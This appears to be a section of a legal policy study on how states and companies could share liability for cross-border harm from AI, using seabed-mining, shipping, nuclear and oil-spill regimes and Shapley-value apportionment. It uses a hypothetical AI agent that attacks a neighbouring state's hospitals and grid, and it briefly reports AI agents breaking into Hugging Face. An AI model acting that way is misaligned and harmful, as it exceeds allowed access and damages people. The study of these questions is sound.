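### The sponsors of seabed mining

No treaty makes one state answer for AI, but under the law of deep-sea mining, a private company already needs a state to sponsor it before it can get a contract to mine the seabed beyond national waters. The minerals there belong to no state, and the International Seabed Authority grants the contracts. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), explains what sponsoring states owe.

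A company needs sponsorship from the state whose nationality it holds and, if another state or its nationals effectively control it, from that state too. No government has to sponsor anyone, and the Chamber treated sponsorship as a deliberate choice. That makes it a good comparison for A's decision to approve the agent's release.

A sponsor must ensure that its company follows the rules. The Chamber treated this as a duty of due diligence, so a state is not liable for every violation by a private company, but it also cannot avoid responsibility simply because the conduct was private. More dangerous activities require more care, and the standard can rise as scientists learn more. Sponsors also have direct duties, such as making sure that victims of pollution can seek compensation. For AI, the equivalent would be letting V's hospitals sue the developer in A's courts.

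The Chamber rejected an argument that sponsors should be liable without fault. As under the cautious position, a sponsor pays only for damage that its own failure caused, and the claimant must prove the link. The mining company bears the main liability. If the company cannot pay in full and its sponsor was careful, the victim bears the rest of the loss. Some states wanted sponsors to cover this gap, but the Chamber found no basis for that in the Convention on the Law of the Sea or in customary law. It suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund.

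This approach would be a poor model for a treaty that names one state to answer for all. Suppose a treaty let V claim only against A, but made A pay only for its own carelessness. If A had been careful and C careless, V would collect nothing. V would be worse off than with no treaty, because it would have given up its claim against C. The table gives V's compensation under both versions, in millions of dollars, assuming V can prove that all three governments were careless.

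| State the treaty names | V collects if that state answers for all three | V collects if it answers only for its own carelessness | Its final cost if it answers for all three and the others repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Developer state) | 900 | 900 | 400 |
| C (Deployer state) | 900 | 900 | 400 |
| B (Host state) | 900 | 300 | 100 |

Two other findings are more useful to V. The Chamber held that when a company has more than one sponsor, the sponsors are jointly and severally liable unless the Authority's regulations provide otherwise. International courts have seldom stated that rule so plainly. But it rests on the Convention's wording and covers states that sponsor the same company. A and C are linked to different companies, so V could not simply apply the rule to them.

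The Chamber also refused to give developing countries a lower general standard. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could have set up subsidiaries in poor ones and obtained sponsorship there in the hope of lighter regulation. The Chamber warned against the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience". But it accepted that the duty to take precautions may be stricter for developed states, because that duty depends on a state's capabilities.

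### When the owner chooses the state

The phrase "of convenience" comes from shipping. Every ship should have one *flag state*, the state that registers it. On the high seas, that state alone normally has authority over the ship, and in return it must control the ship effectively. A foreign government with a complaint therefore has one state to approach. But the shipowner chooses that state, which need not be the owner's own country. After the Second World War, registries open to foreign owners grew in Panama, Liberia and Honduras, which offered lower taxes and lighter rules.

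Ships now commonly fly the flag of a country other than their owner's. Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, but only 562 flew the Greek flag, the Greek newspaper To Vima reported. According to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, Greek, Chinese and Japanese owners have the largest fleets, while Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registries. Liberia's registry has about 18 per cent of the world's cargo capacity. Estimates of the share of the world fleet under flags of convenience differ. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, gives more than 70 per cent, while *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping institute ISL, counts only the ten largest open registries.

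Governments tried to limit this choice. Since 1958, treaties have required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state without defining it. In a 1999 case, Guinea argued that it need not recognise the flag of the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because the link was missing. ITLOS ruled that the requirement was meant to make flag states perform their duties better, and did not allow other states to challenge a registration.

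ITLOS's *M/V “Virginia G”* judgment of 2014 confirmed this. Guinea-Bissau had seized a Panamanian-flagged tanker that was refuelling fishing boats off its coast. An Irish company had chartered the ship, most of the crew were Cuban, and Guinea-Bissau's officials had described it as belonging to a Spanish company. Guinea-Bissau called Panama's flag a flag of convenience. The tribunal held that a state can register a ship without first having a genuine link to it. The genuine link requirement obliges the state to exercise effective control over the ship once it is registered, and Panama had done so, partly through annual inspections that it delegated to a private organisation. The tribunal also let Panama claim for everyone with an interest in the ship, whatever their nationality.

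A 1986 treaty would have gone further. It aimed to stop owners from registering ships abroad merely for financial reasons, according to *United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships*, a summary by IAPH, an international association of ports. The treaty needs 40 parties with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect, and it is still not in force, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies sur les conditions d'immatriculation des navires*.

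The results have been better than the phrase suggests. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reported that the five largest open registries each had at most one negative mark out of 19. The table comes from the International Chamber of Shipping, a trade association of shipowners, but it uses outside evidence such as port inspections. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks a small state can control a large foreign-owned fleet if it uses reputable inspectors, cooperates with other governments and removes bad ships from its register.

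In Cavalcanti de Mello Filho's view, the greater danger is a government that does not want to control its ships. In 2018 Gabon authorised a company based in the United Arab Emirates to run its ship registry. By 2024 the registry was the world's fastest-growing by tonnage because of the "shadow fleet", a group of old and often badly maintained tankers that carry mainly sanctioned oil. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that other states may refuse to recognise such a government's flag, but ITLOS has not gone that far.

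The UN's shipping agency lists 587 ships under false flags, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026), and almost 40 governments have reported misuse of their flags. *Iranian Shadow Fleet Reliance on False Flags for Sanctions Evasion* (2026), from the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, describes a private network that once registered ships legitimately for countries such as Dominica and Guyana, and kept issuing some of their flags after they withdrew its authority.

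This choice would matter more in an AI treaty that named one state than it does in shipping. A flag state must exercise control over its ships, but it does not have to pay for every accident at sea. The state named in an AI treaty would owe V the whole 900 million dollars. Careful governments would therefore be reluctant to use lax rules to attract foreign AI companies. The governments most willing to do so might be those that had no money or did not intend to pay, and V could then claim only from a state that would not pay. The choice of state should therefore depend partly on which activity is hardest to move. Few countries have companies that can train leading models, which is a point in favour of naming A.

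### Which state is the developer's?

Naming the Developer state works only if everyone can tell which state that is. This is harder after *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on new data, often to suit it to a particular job. Suppose A's company publishes its model, a firm in state D fine-tunes it so that it no longer refuses dangerous commands, and C's firm then deploys the modified version.

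If the treaty named the state where most of the training took place, A would pay for harm caused by a change it never saw. If it named the state of the last firm to alter the model, A's company could have an affiliate in a lenient country make a trivial adjustment before each release to shift responsibility there. The seabed opinion suggests how to avoid that. The Chamber counted the disposal of waste water at sea as mining, because leaving it out would have excluded some of the most hazardous work from the sponsors' duties. For the same reason, fine-tuning that changes a model's dangerous behaviour should count as development.

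A treaty could then make A answer by default and let A recover the whole sum from D if A proved that D's changes caused the damage. V would not have to compare the original agent with the changed version, which A could do far more easily because its company still has the original. In the running case A's claim against D would probably fail, since the agent had already failed its test before it left A.

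Subsidiaries raise a different problem. Suppose A's company creates a subsidiary in state E, and the subsidiary signs the contract with C's firm. A would say that a company from E supplied the agent, and E would say that the training took place elsewhere. On the definition used here, A is still the Developer state. But the company could go further and have the subsidiary own the model and pay its parent to train it.

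The sponsorship rule deals with this well because it includes both the state of nationality and the state of effective control. E would answer for the subsidiary registered there, and A would answer for it because a company from A controls it. If the two states were jointly and severally liable, as multiple sponsors are, V could claim the full amount from either, and A's company would gain little by registering the subsidiary in E. The treaty should also fix the Developer state on the day of release, so that a company could not change it by moving its headquarters after an accident.

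## The company pays first and states stand behind it

Naming one state in advance still leaves taxpayers paying for the harm to V, although private companies built, hosted and deployed the agent. Under the fifth position, V's hospitals and power companies first claim from a company, whose compulsory insurance pays them. If that money runs out, a common fund pays more, and governments pay last.

Governments have accepted this arrangement more readily than a duty to pay first themselves. Their treaties on nuclear plants, oil tankers and hazardous waste make companies primarily liable, and they have accepted primary liability themselves essentially only for space objects. The arrangement is also justified because a company that creates a risk for profit should bear its cost, which then becomes part of the price its customers pay.

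### What the Commission recommended in 2006

The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) set out the general version of this position. They deal with the aftermath of an accident, whereas the prevention articles of 2001 apply before one. They are written for cases in which the government was careful and V would therefore otherwise recover nothing.

Under Principle 4, each state should ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" for foreign victims of hazardous activities on its territory or under its jurisdiction. The state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to hold insurance or another financial guarantee. Where appropriate, it should also require the industry to set up a fund. If these measures do not provide enough money, the state should ensure that more is available.

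A state does not necessarily have to pay compensation with its own money. The Commission also wrote that compensation can be adequate even if it is less than the full loss, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate to the damage. A payment of 700 million dollars to V might pass that test, but 200 million probably would not.

The Commission dropped the fault requirement mainly because industries keep the workings of complex technology secret, so victims cannot fairly be expected to prove carelessness. V would still have to prove that the agent caused its loss. The Commission saw a better case for requiring fault when an activity is not dangerous. It declined to list dangerous activities, partly because the risk depends on how and where somebody carries out the activity, which is also true of AI agents.

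It is less clear whom V should claim from. The Commission defined the operator as whoever is "in command or control of the activity" when the incident occurs. This suggests C's firm, which chose the agent's task. But control can also include holding the permit for an activity, and A's company held the approval to release the agent. The Commission added that the aim is to place primary liability on the party with the most effective control of the risk, or the ability to pay. Tanker treaties, for example, make the ship's owner liable even when someone else has chartered the ship. An AI treaty could similarly make A's company liable.

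Under Principle 6, victims in V should have court remedies in the state where the activity took place that are no less prompt, adequate and effective than those available to local victims. This prevents discrimination, but if A's law gives its own citizens very little, V's citizens can get equally little.

The principles are not binding, and they share the main weakness of the 2001 articles, which is that they cover only harm through "physical consequences". In 2022 the General Assembly's legal committee proposed commending them to governments again and returning to the subject at the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in 2027 (UN General Assembly, *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities*, 2022). Egypt wanted a binding treaty, while Türkiye, Australia, Canada and New Zealand preferred to keep the texts as guidance (United Nations, *Sixth Committee Speakers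 Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts*). Sixteen years after the Commission finished the principles, governments had not agreed on whether to negotiate a treaty.

### How nuclear liability works

Nuclear power has the most developed version of this system. Suppose an accident at a plant in one member state contaminates farms in another.

1. The farmers claim from the plant's operator, without proving fault. They cannot claim from the company that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve, because the treaty channels every claim to the operator.
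2. The courts of the state where the accident happened hear all the claims, and other member states enforce their judgments.
3. The operator's compulsory insurance pays up to a fixed sum, which in many countries is also the limit of the operator's liability.
4. The government of that state adds public money, up to a second limit.
5. Under some treaties, the other member states then contribute as well.

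The United States adopted an early version of this arrangement in 1957, when neither power companies nor insurers would accept the risk of a reactor accident alone. Tran describes how the Price-Anderson Act combined private insurance with a federal guarantee. The Paris Convention, which covers mainly western European countries, now provides three layers of compensation: at least 700 million euros from the operator's insurance, 500 million from the state and 300 million from the member states together. A loss the size of V's would use up the first layer and part of the second.

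The 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation aims to create one worldwide fund. Each member guarantees the first 300 million special drawing rights (an IMF accounting unit), or roughly 420 million dollars. If the damage is greater, all members contribute, mostly in proportion to their nuclear capacity. The treaty reserves half of this extra money for victims outside the country where the accident happened. An AI treaty should copy that rule, because otherwise V's hospitals might have to compete for the same money with many more victims in A. The Commission wrote in 2006 that the fund might exceed a billion dollars, but its size depends on which states join.

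Membership has always been a difficulty. Until the late 1980s, the Paris Convention and the Vienna Convention operated independently, so victims in a member country of one had no automatic claim over an accident in a member country of the other. Tran also notes that careful countries objected to paying for mismanagement elsewhere, and that China stayed outside both systems. An AI treaty without the United States and China would miss most of the companies that train leading models.

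The system also depends on a reactor staying in one place, so that everyone knows which company runs it, which court hears the claims and which government pays the second layer. In the running case, drafters would have to choose whether the accident happened in B, where the servers ran, in C, where the firm gave the agent its task, or in V, where the power failed.

### The quarrel over suppliers

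Channelling helps victims because they know whom to sue, and it protects everyone else, including a supplier whose defective part caused the accident. Germany and Austria contested this when governments drafted the Paris Convention. Under the usual rule, the operator can recover from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if somebody caused the damage intentionally.

India's 2010 nuclear liability law set a different rule. Victims still claimed from the operator, but the operator could then recover from a supplier that had delivered defective equipment or poor services, even if their contract did not provide for it. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, run by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, had killed thousands of people, and parliament wanted to stop suppliers from hiding "behind corporate shells", as Mondaq's *India's Nuclear Sector Opens for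 Business* puts it.

The recourse rule was a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the Indian market, according to *SHANTI Act*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. In 2015 the two governments tried to solve the problem with an insurance pool. It attracted little interest, largely because the industry worried about the cost and the remaining risk (*Back in Play*, by the American think tank CSIS). In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act, which gives operators recourse only under an express contract term or for intentional damage. Operators of the largest plants are liable for up to 30 billion rupees, and the government covers the rest up to 300 million special drawing rights (Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025)).

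India kept its rule for 15 years and then gave it up to attract suppliers. The same conflict would arise over AI if a treaty channelled claims to C's firm, because A's company would then be a supplier. A's company released an agent that had failed a safety test, yet it would owe nothing unless its contract with C's firm said otherwise. A small deployer that needs a leading model is unlikely to get such a term. The Future of Life Institute claims that developers already use contracts to pass liability to businesses that can do little to test the models.

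An AI treaty should therefore either channel claims to the developer or preserve the deployer's right to recover from the developer, whatever their contract says. Developers might refuse to sell in countries that chose the second option, as reactor companies did in India. Refusing would be harder if most large markets had adopted the same rule.

### Oil buyers pay into a fund

When a tanker spills oil, the shipowner pays first, up to a limit and without proof of fault. A fund then pays additional compensation. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund, so those who benefit from the transport share its risk.

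Under the 1992 oil spill treaties, the owner of one of the largest ships owed at most 59.7 million special drawing rights for a spill, and the fund normally brought the total compensation available to 135 million. These limits were too low for a bad spill, but governments changed them only after the tanker *Erika* sank off the French coast in December 1999. They raised the limits to 89.77 million and 203 million from November 2003 and created an optional third layer of compensation.

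The oil-spill system of raising money suits AI better than the nuclear one, because oil receivers contribute wherever the spill happens and nobody has to decide which government failed. For AI, the contributors could be developers, cloud companies or large customers. A contribution of 0.1 per cent on annual AI sales of 200 billion dollars would bring the fund 200 million dollars a year.

But use of AI is harder to measure than tonnes of oil. Sales would work as a measure for models that companies rent out, but not for free models that people run on their own machines. Careful companies would also subsidise careless ones unless the fund charged more to companies whose models kept causing accidents.

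### Proposals for AI companies

Several writers have proposed liability without fault for AI companies, but they disagree about which company should pay. The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 would direct claims to the companies that trained, altered or released the model, if they used a very large amount of computing power. Each would owe the whole sum and could recover shares from the others. Deployers and cloud companies would owe nothing under the bill, but they could still be liable under other laws. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

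Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) suggests that American courts might instead hold the hosting provider and the user of the model jointly liable. In the running case, this would make B's data centre and C's firm pay rather than A's company. Porcaro wrote after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. OpenAI was both developer and user in that incident, so it does not help much in choosing between the two approaches.

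The bill also covers only harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes more than a billion dollars in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. V's loss of 900 million dollars is below the property threshold. V's power grid probably does not count as critical infrastructure, because the bill uses an American definition of systems vital to the United States. Unless enough people had died or been seriously injured, V would probably get nothing. The bill also requires no insurance and creates no fund, so even a victim with a good claim could collect only what the developer was able to pay.

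In a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Weil argued that a company might be bankrupt after a catastrophe, so the threat of paying for one would not make it careful enough. He proposed compulsory insurance, and punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. A court that followed him might order A's company to pay more than V's 900 million. However, the Commission wrote in 2006 that compensation should not punish and that victims should not profit from it. Punitive damages could go to a common fund so that victims would not profit, but they would still punish the company.

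Tran is the most interested in pooled compensation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people in poorer countries for vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault, even where courts hardly worked. Tran thinks a similar scheme for AI is defensible but public funding for it is much harder to justify. Vaccines protected everyone, whereas private companies develop AI mostly for profit. If a government guaranteed the scheme, the public could end up covering the losses while the companies kept the profits. The case for public money is stronger where a government is a partner in the project or uses the system itself.

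Tran, who does not propose a particular institution, lists other obstacles. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. A high insurance requirement could shut out firms in poorer countries, and a low one would leave victims undercompensated. States with few AI companies would ask why they should contribute, and rivalry between the United States and China makes any common fund difficult. These obstacles are most serious for a fund that governments pay for, and a levy on the industry would avoid some of them.

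Insurers also need to estimate the risk. Some have begun to sell cover for losses from generative AI, such as those caused by a chatbot's false statements. Those losses are small and mostly independent of one another. A fault in a popular agent could damage thousands of firms on the same day, which is much harder to insure.

### What European law provides

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the victim can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union. This gives the victim a defendant whose assets a European court can reach.

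The directive also eases the problem of A's secret file. Once a victim shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. National laws can no longer cap the company's total liability.

If V were a member of the Union, the directive would help its injured patients but not its hospitals or power companies, because only individuals can claim and property and data used solely for professional purposes are excluded. Most of V's loss would therefore not be covered. It may also be unclear who "imports" a model that customers reach over the internet. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have helped victims prove carelessness, but the Union never adopted it.

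The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. Signing does not bind a state to the whole treaty. To take effect, the treaty needed five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

The treaty requires its parties to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. They must ensure that people affected can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent authority. This could help a patient in A whom an AI system wrongly refused treatment. It would do little for V, because the treaty does not set any company's liability, require insurance or create a fund. The treaty also lets each state choose how to deal with risks from private companies and whether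 to apply it to activities that protect national security.

### The running case with 200 million dollars of insurance

Suppose a treaty channels V's claim to A's company and requires 200 million dollars of insurance. The insurer pays that sum, leaving 700 million unpaid. The table shows, in millions of dollars, who bears the remainder under five versions of the treaty.

| Version of the treaty | Insurer | Company | Industry fund | Governments | V |
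|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, and the company can pay | 200 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No cap, but the company has only 50 million | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 650 |
| Liability capped at 200 million, no fund | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Same cap, fund pays up to 300 million | 200 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 400 |
| Same cap and fund, governments pay the rest | 200 | 0 | 300 | 400 | 0 |

If the developer is large and solvent, V does best under the simplest rule, which is no cap. The cap creates the need for a fund and public money. Its defenders argue that insurers need a known maximum and that companies should get something in return for giving up the defence that they were careful. These are reasonable arguments for a cap, but not for one as low as 200 million when a single accident costs 900 million.

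Many treaties lift the cap if the company was at fault. V could then use the failed safety test to claim the other 700 million from A's company, but V would again have to prove carelessness with evidence that the company holds. The Commission suggested reversing the burden of proof, so that the company would have to prove it was careful.

The treaty should also leave V's claims against governments intact, as the 2006 principles do. Suppose there is a cap and no fund, and V can prove only that C's regulator was careless. If C owes only its own share, which is 400 million, V still bears 300 million. If C owes all the loss it helped to cause, it pays the remaining 700 million. A treaty that abolished these claims in exchange for 200 million of insurance would be worse for V than no treaty.

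Governments would also have to divide the 400 million in the last row. Under the 2006 principles, the relevant state is the one where the activity took place, which could be any of the three. If the governments used the ratio from the earlier equal split, A and C would each pay about 178 million and B about 44 million. If none of the governments had been careless, that ratio would make no sense, and they would need a formula fixed in advance, such as one based on each country's share of AI sales.

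### How companies can avoid paying

A developer could make the contract through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. V would then win its case but could collect only 50 million dollars, as in the second row of the table. The Commission's definition of an operator can include a parent company that actually controls the activity, and the Future of Life Institute's bill covers companies that manage the developer's work from day to day. Such rules help, but suing a parent can be slow. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, French towns and businesses sued the owner and its American parent in the United States. The trial court awarded about 85 million dollars, nearly half of it interest, but the case took 13 years, including the appeal.

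Compulsory insurance protects victims better because the insurer can pay even if the subsidiary cannot. It works only if a regulator checks the policy before the AI system's release and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

A country can also openly limit what a company pays by setting a low liability cap. India's SHANTI Act limits the operator's liability for the smallest nuclear reactors to one billion rupees, roughly 11 million dollars (Mondaq's *SHANTI Act*), and the government promises further compensation beyond that. A country that wanted to attract AI companies might set a similar cap without promising any further compensation. The Commission warned that a limit that is too low could become a licence to injure others. A treaty would need to set a minimum cap for all members and raise it regularly.

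Finally, a company's home courts may protect it from having to pay. If a court in V orders A's company to pay 900 million dollars and the company has no property in V, the victims must ask a court in A to enforce the judgment, and that court may refuse. In 2011 a court in Ecuador ordered the American oil company Chevron to pay billions of dollars for pollution in the Amazon. Chevron had no significant assets there, and in 2014 an American judge blocked enforcement in the United States after finding that the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud. Courts need some power to refuse because some foreign judgments are corrupt, but that power can also protect a company from a judgment that was honestly reached.

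The 2019 Hague Convention on enforcing foreign judgments would not solve V's problem. For accidents, it covers judgments from the state where the harmful act took place. A's company trained and released the agent in A, so a judgment from V's courts would not be covered. The treaty also covers only physical injury and damage to tangible property, not lost data.

V's victims could instead sue in A, but A's courts might refuse to hear the case. When India brought its Bhopal claims in the United States, the court declined them because it considered Indian courts more suitable. India had claimed more than a billion dollars from Union Carbide but settled for 470 million. An AI treaty would have to name a court that must hear the claims and require other member states to enforce its judgments, as the nuclear treaties do for their members.

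## Can each state's share of the harm be measured?

Somebody has to divide V's loss unless one payer bears all of it permanently. The division may happen before V is paid, when a state that has paid V seeks contributions from the others, or when governments top up an insurance fund.

The running case has so far split each part of the loss equally among the states at fault for it, so A and C owed 400 million dollars each and B owed 100 million. Lawyers and economists have proposed other ways to divide a loss, known as keys, and some would give very different amounts.

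### Six possible keys

The simplest rule is to divide the harm equally, so A, B and C pay 300 million dollars each. French law falls back on this rule when nobody was at fault and nobody can establish how much each party contributed, as Bruno Deffains explains in an introduction to Ferey and Dehez (2016), *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*. The Principles of European Tort Law, a model code written by legal scholars, presume equal shares when several activities probably contributed and nobody can trace a particular part of the damage to any of them. Equal division makes sense as a last resort because it needs little evidence. But each state's share depends only on how many states are responsible. If a second host government had ignored the same warning, A's bill would drop from 300 to 225 million dollars, although A had been just as careless.

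A tribunal could instead assign a larger share to the government that behaved worse. French courts consider how serious each wrongdoer's fault was, along with its causal role. This approach suits a duty of care, since the tribunal has already judged each government's conduct. B might bear the largest share, because ignoring a message that hospitals are failing looks worse than misreading a test. However, degrees of fault are hard to express in numbers. *Apportionment and causative potency* (Cheifetz, 2005) quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote in 1951 that a judge assessing degrees of negligence is "trying to measure the immeasurable".

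In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) defends causal contribution, the view that a wrongdoer owes compensation only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. The argument is based on corrective justice, the idea that the law should make people repair the losses they wrongfully cause, which gives no reason to make them pay for anyone else's part.

The control test, which the International Law Commission favoured in 2006, points to whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. But A could have repaired the model, B could have switched it off and C could have limited its access, and there is no common scale for comparing these powers. Control is therefore more useful for deciding who pays first than for working out percentage shares.

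Dividing responsibility by benefit makes those who profit from an activity pay for its accidents, as oil buyers do through the tanker fund. If 60 per cent of the income from the agent went to A's company, 30 per cent to C's firm and 10 per cent to B's data centre, their states would owe 540, 270 and 90 million dollars. These shares are a poor guide to who did what. Napel and Welter (2021), in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, found that dividing damages among price-fixing firms by sales or profits mostly gives different shares from dividing them by how much each firm added to the harm. Sales may still help when the culprit is unknown. American courts have sometimes divided liability by market share among makers of identical harmful products, and a tribunal could do the same if V could not tell which of several similar agents had attacked it.

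The last key, ability to pay, largely determines what each country contributes to the UN's budget. Using it would partly answer Chimni's complaint that the law of shared responsibility ignores the position of poorer states. It is a reasonable choice for a common fund that pays after an accident nobody could have prevented. It is harder to justify for dividing a loss between careless governments, because a rich state could end up paying most of the loss that followed a poorer state's refusal to answer a warning.

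### Counting the three failures in every order

One way to calculate causal contribution is the Shapley value, a formula for dividing what a group produces together, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) applies it to people who jointly cause damage. Dehez and Ferey's later work concentrates on successive injuries, in which one wrongdoer aggravates harm that others began, as in the running case.

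The calculation starts with the loss V would have suffered if only some of the three governments had been careless:

- Any one failure alone would have caused no loss, because the attack needed both a dangerous agent and unrestricted access.
- A's and C's failures without B's would have cost 600 million dollars, because a careful B would have stopped the agent after the warning.
- A's and B's failures, or B's and C's, would have cost nothing.
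- All three failures together cost 900 million.

The next step is to add the failures one at a time and record how much each adds to the loss. Since the result depends on the order, the formula averages the results over all six possible orders. The table shows the amounts in millions of dollars.

| Order of counting | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 300 | 600 |
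| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| B, C, A | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 400 | 100 | 400 |

These are the same shares as before. The formula gives the same result whether a tribunal applies it to the whole loss or to each part separately and then adds the results. Within each part, every failure was equally necessary.

Ferey and Dehez add two limits on any fair division. Each state or group of states should pay at least the damage it would have caused without the others, and at most the damage it added to what the others would have caused. B should therefore pay at most 300 million, and A and C together at least 600 million. An equal three-way split puts B exactly at its limit. If B had needed time to react, so that its neglect added only 200 million, a payment of 300 million would exceed its limit. The Shapley value would then assign about 67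 million to B and about 417 million each to A and C.

A tribunal can take fault into account within these limits, as the English Court of Appeal did in a 2001 case. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak after childhood polio, tripped on the forecourt of her employer, Barclays Bank, and the hospital negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank paid her the full £165,953 and claimed a contribution from the hospital trust. The court attributed £53,945 to the fall alone, which the bank had to bear. It assigned 25 per cent of the other £112,008, for the amputation, to the bank and 75 per cent to the trust. In total, the bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006. Ferey and Dehez point out that this division is a Shapley value with weights for fault.

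If a tribunal thought A's fault twice as serious as B's or C's, A would pay 400 million of the first 600 million dollars and 150 million of the last 300 million, for a total of 550 million. C would pay 275 million in total and B 75 million. If B's fault were instead three times as serious as each of the others', B would owe 180 million. A tribunal that applied those same weights to the whole loss in one step would charge B 540 million, far more than the damage its silence could have caused. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, warns against one-step division for this reason.

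### Why this formula and not another

Other formulas can divide a joint loss. One starts with the loss each state could have prevented (900, 300 and 900 million) and subtracts the same amount from each figure so that the shares add up to the total loss. A and C would owe 500 million each, and B would receive 100 million even though it ignored a warning. Another, the nucleolus, minimises the strongest complaint that any state or group could make. It gives A and C 375 million each and B 150 million, which looks reasonable, but B's share can change with the amount of damage that occurred before V warned it. Ferey and Dehez prove that, for successive injuries, only the Shapley value covers the exact loss, keeps each share independent of earlier damage, and gives equal shares to two consecutive wrongdoers if the earlier one did no immediate damage of its own.

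The formula also works where the usual test of causation fails. Suppose the agent could have reached V through C's firm or through a firm in state D, both regulators had carelessly allowed it, and either route alone would have caused the whole 900 million dollar loss. C and D can each argue that the other's mistake would have caused the loss anyway. If a tribunal accepted both arguments, A would pay everything. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the formula to a case with the same structure, a lake polluted by three firms, and assigns two thirds to the indispensable polluter and one sixth to each of the others. A would owe 600 million dollars, and C and D 150 million each.

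How the loss is divided also affects how governments behave. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) shows that if wrongdoers can excuse themselves by blaming each other, all of them may stay careless. Shapley shares avoid this when the wrongdoers act at the same time. But when failures follow one another, the best incentives may require each state to pay for everything it could have prevented. A, B and C would then pay 2.1 billion dollars in total for a loss of 900 million, so Ferey and Dehez accept weaker incentives to keep the total fair.

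### Do causes come in amounts?

Some philosophers think causal contribution can't be measured because it doesn't come in degrees. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio compares two plausible measures: how close a cause comes to being necessary for the result, and how close it comes to being sufficient. These measures sometimes conflict, and Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between them.

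Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, list several more measures of causal contribution, including how necessary a cause was and how close it came to being sufficient. In their example of a forest fire, oxygen was more necessary than lightning, because a careless smoker might have started the fire without the lightning. Lightning came much closer to being sufficient, because forests full of oxygen seldom burn. One theorist ranks causes by how close they are in time to the result. In the running case, that would make B the main cause of the last 300 million dollars of damage, simply because its failure came last.

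Baron and colleagues suggest measuring the amount of harm a person caused, rather than the degree to which they caused it. For example, we can say that someone whose waste pollutes more of a lake is more to blame without a theory of degrees of causation. This works well for B, whose neglect led to at most 300 million of the 900 million, but it does not separate A from C, since each was necessary for the whole loss. Strassfeld, in *Causal Comparisons*, thinks courts can still compare causes if they combine a comparison of hypothetical scenarios with a comparison of responsibility.

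The critics are probably right that no fact makes A's causal share exactly 400 million dollars. This weakens the method less than it seems to, because B's limit of 300 million and the finding that A's and C's failures were both necessary rest on evidence. Treating A and C equally is then a choice, which a treaty could make in advance or a tribunal could adjust for fault. The formula's advantage is that governments can see which principles they are accepting before they know what they will owe.

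### When C refuses to pay

Even exact shares do not help if a state will not pay. Suppose a tribunal sets the Shapley shares and C refuses to pay its 400 million dollars. The table shows, in millions of dollars, who bears the loss until somebody collects from C.

| Rule | A | B | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state owes only its own share | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Each owes all the loss it helped to cause, and V collects 900 from A | 800 | 100 | 0 |
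| Same rule, but V collects 600 from A and 300 from B | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Same rule, with C's share spread over A and B | 750 | 150 | 0 |

Several liability leaves V to bear the gap. Joint and several liability shifts it to A and B, but how much each bears depends on how V divides its claim between them. If A pays everything, it can recover B's 100 million share and bears the remaining 800 million. If V collects 300 million from B first and the rest from A, B has paid three times its share but cannot recover the excess from A, because A has also paid more than its share.

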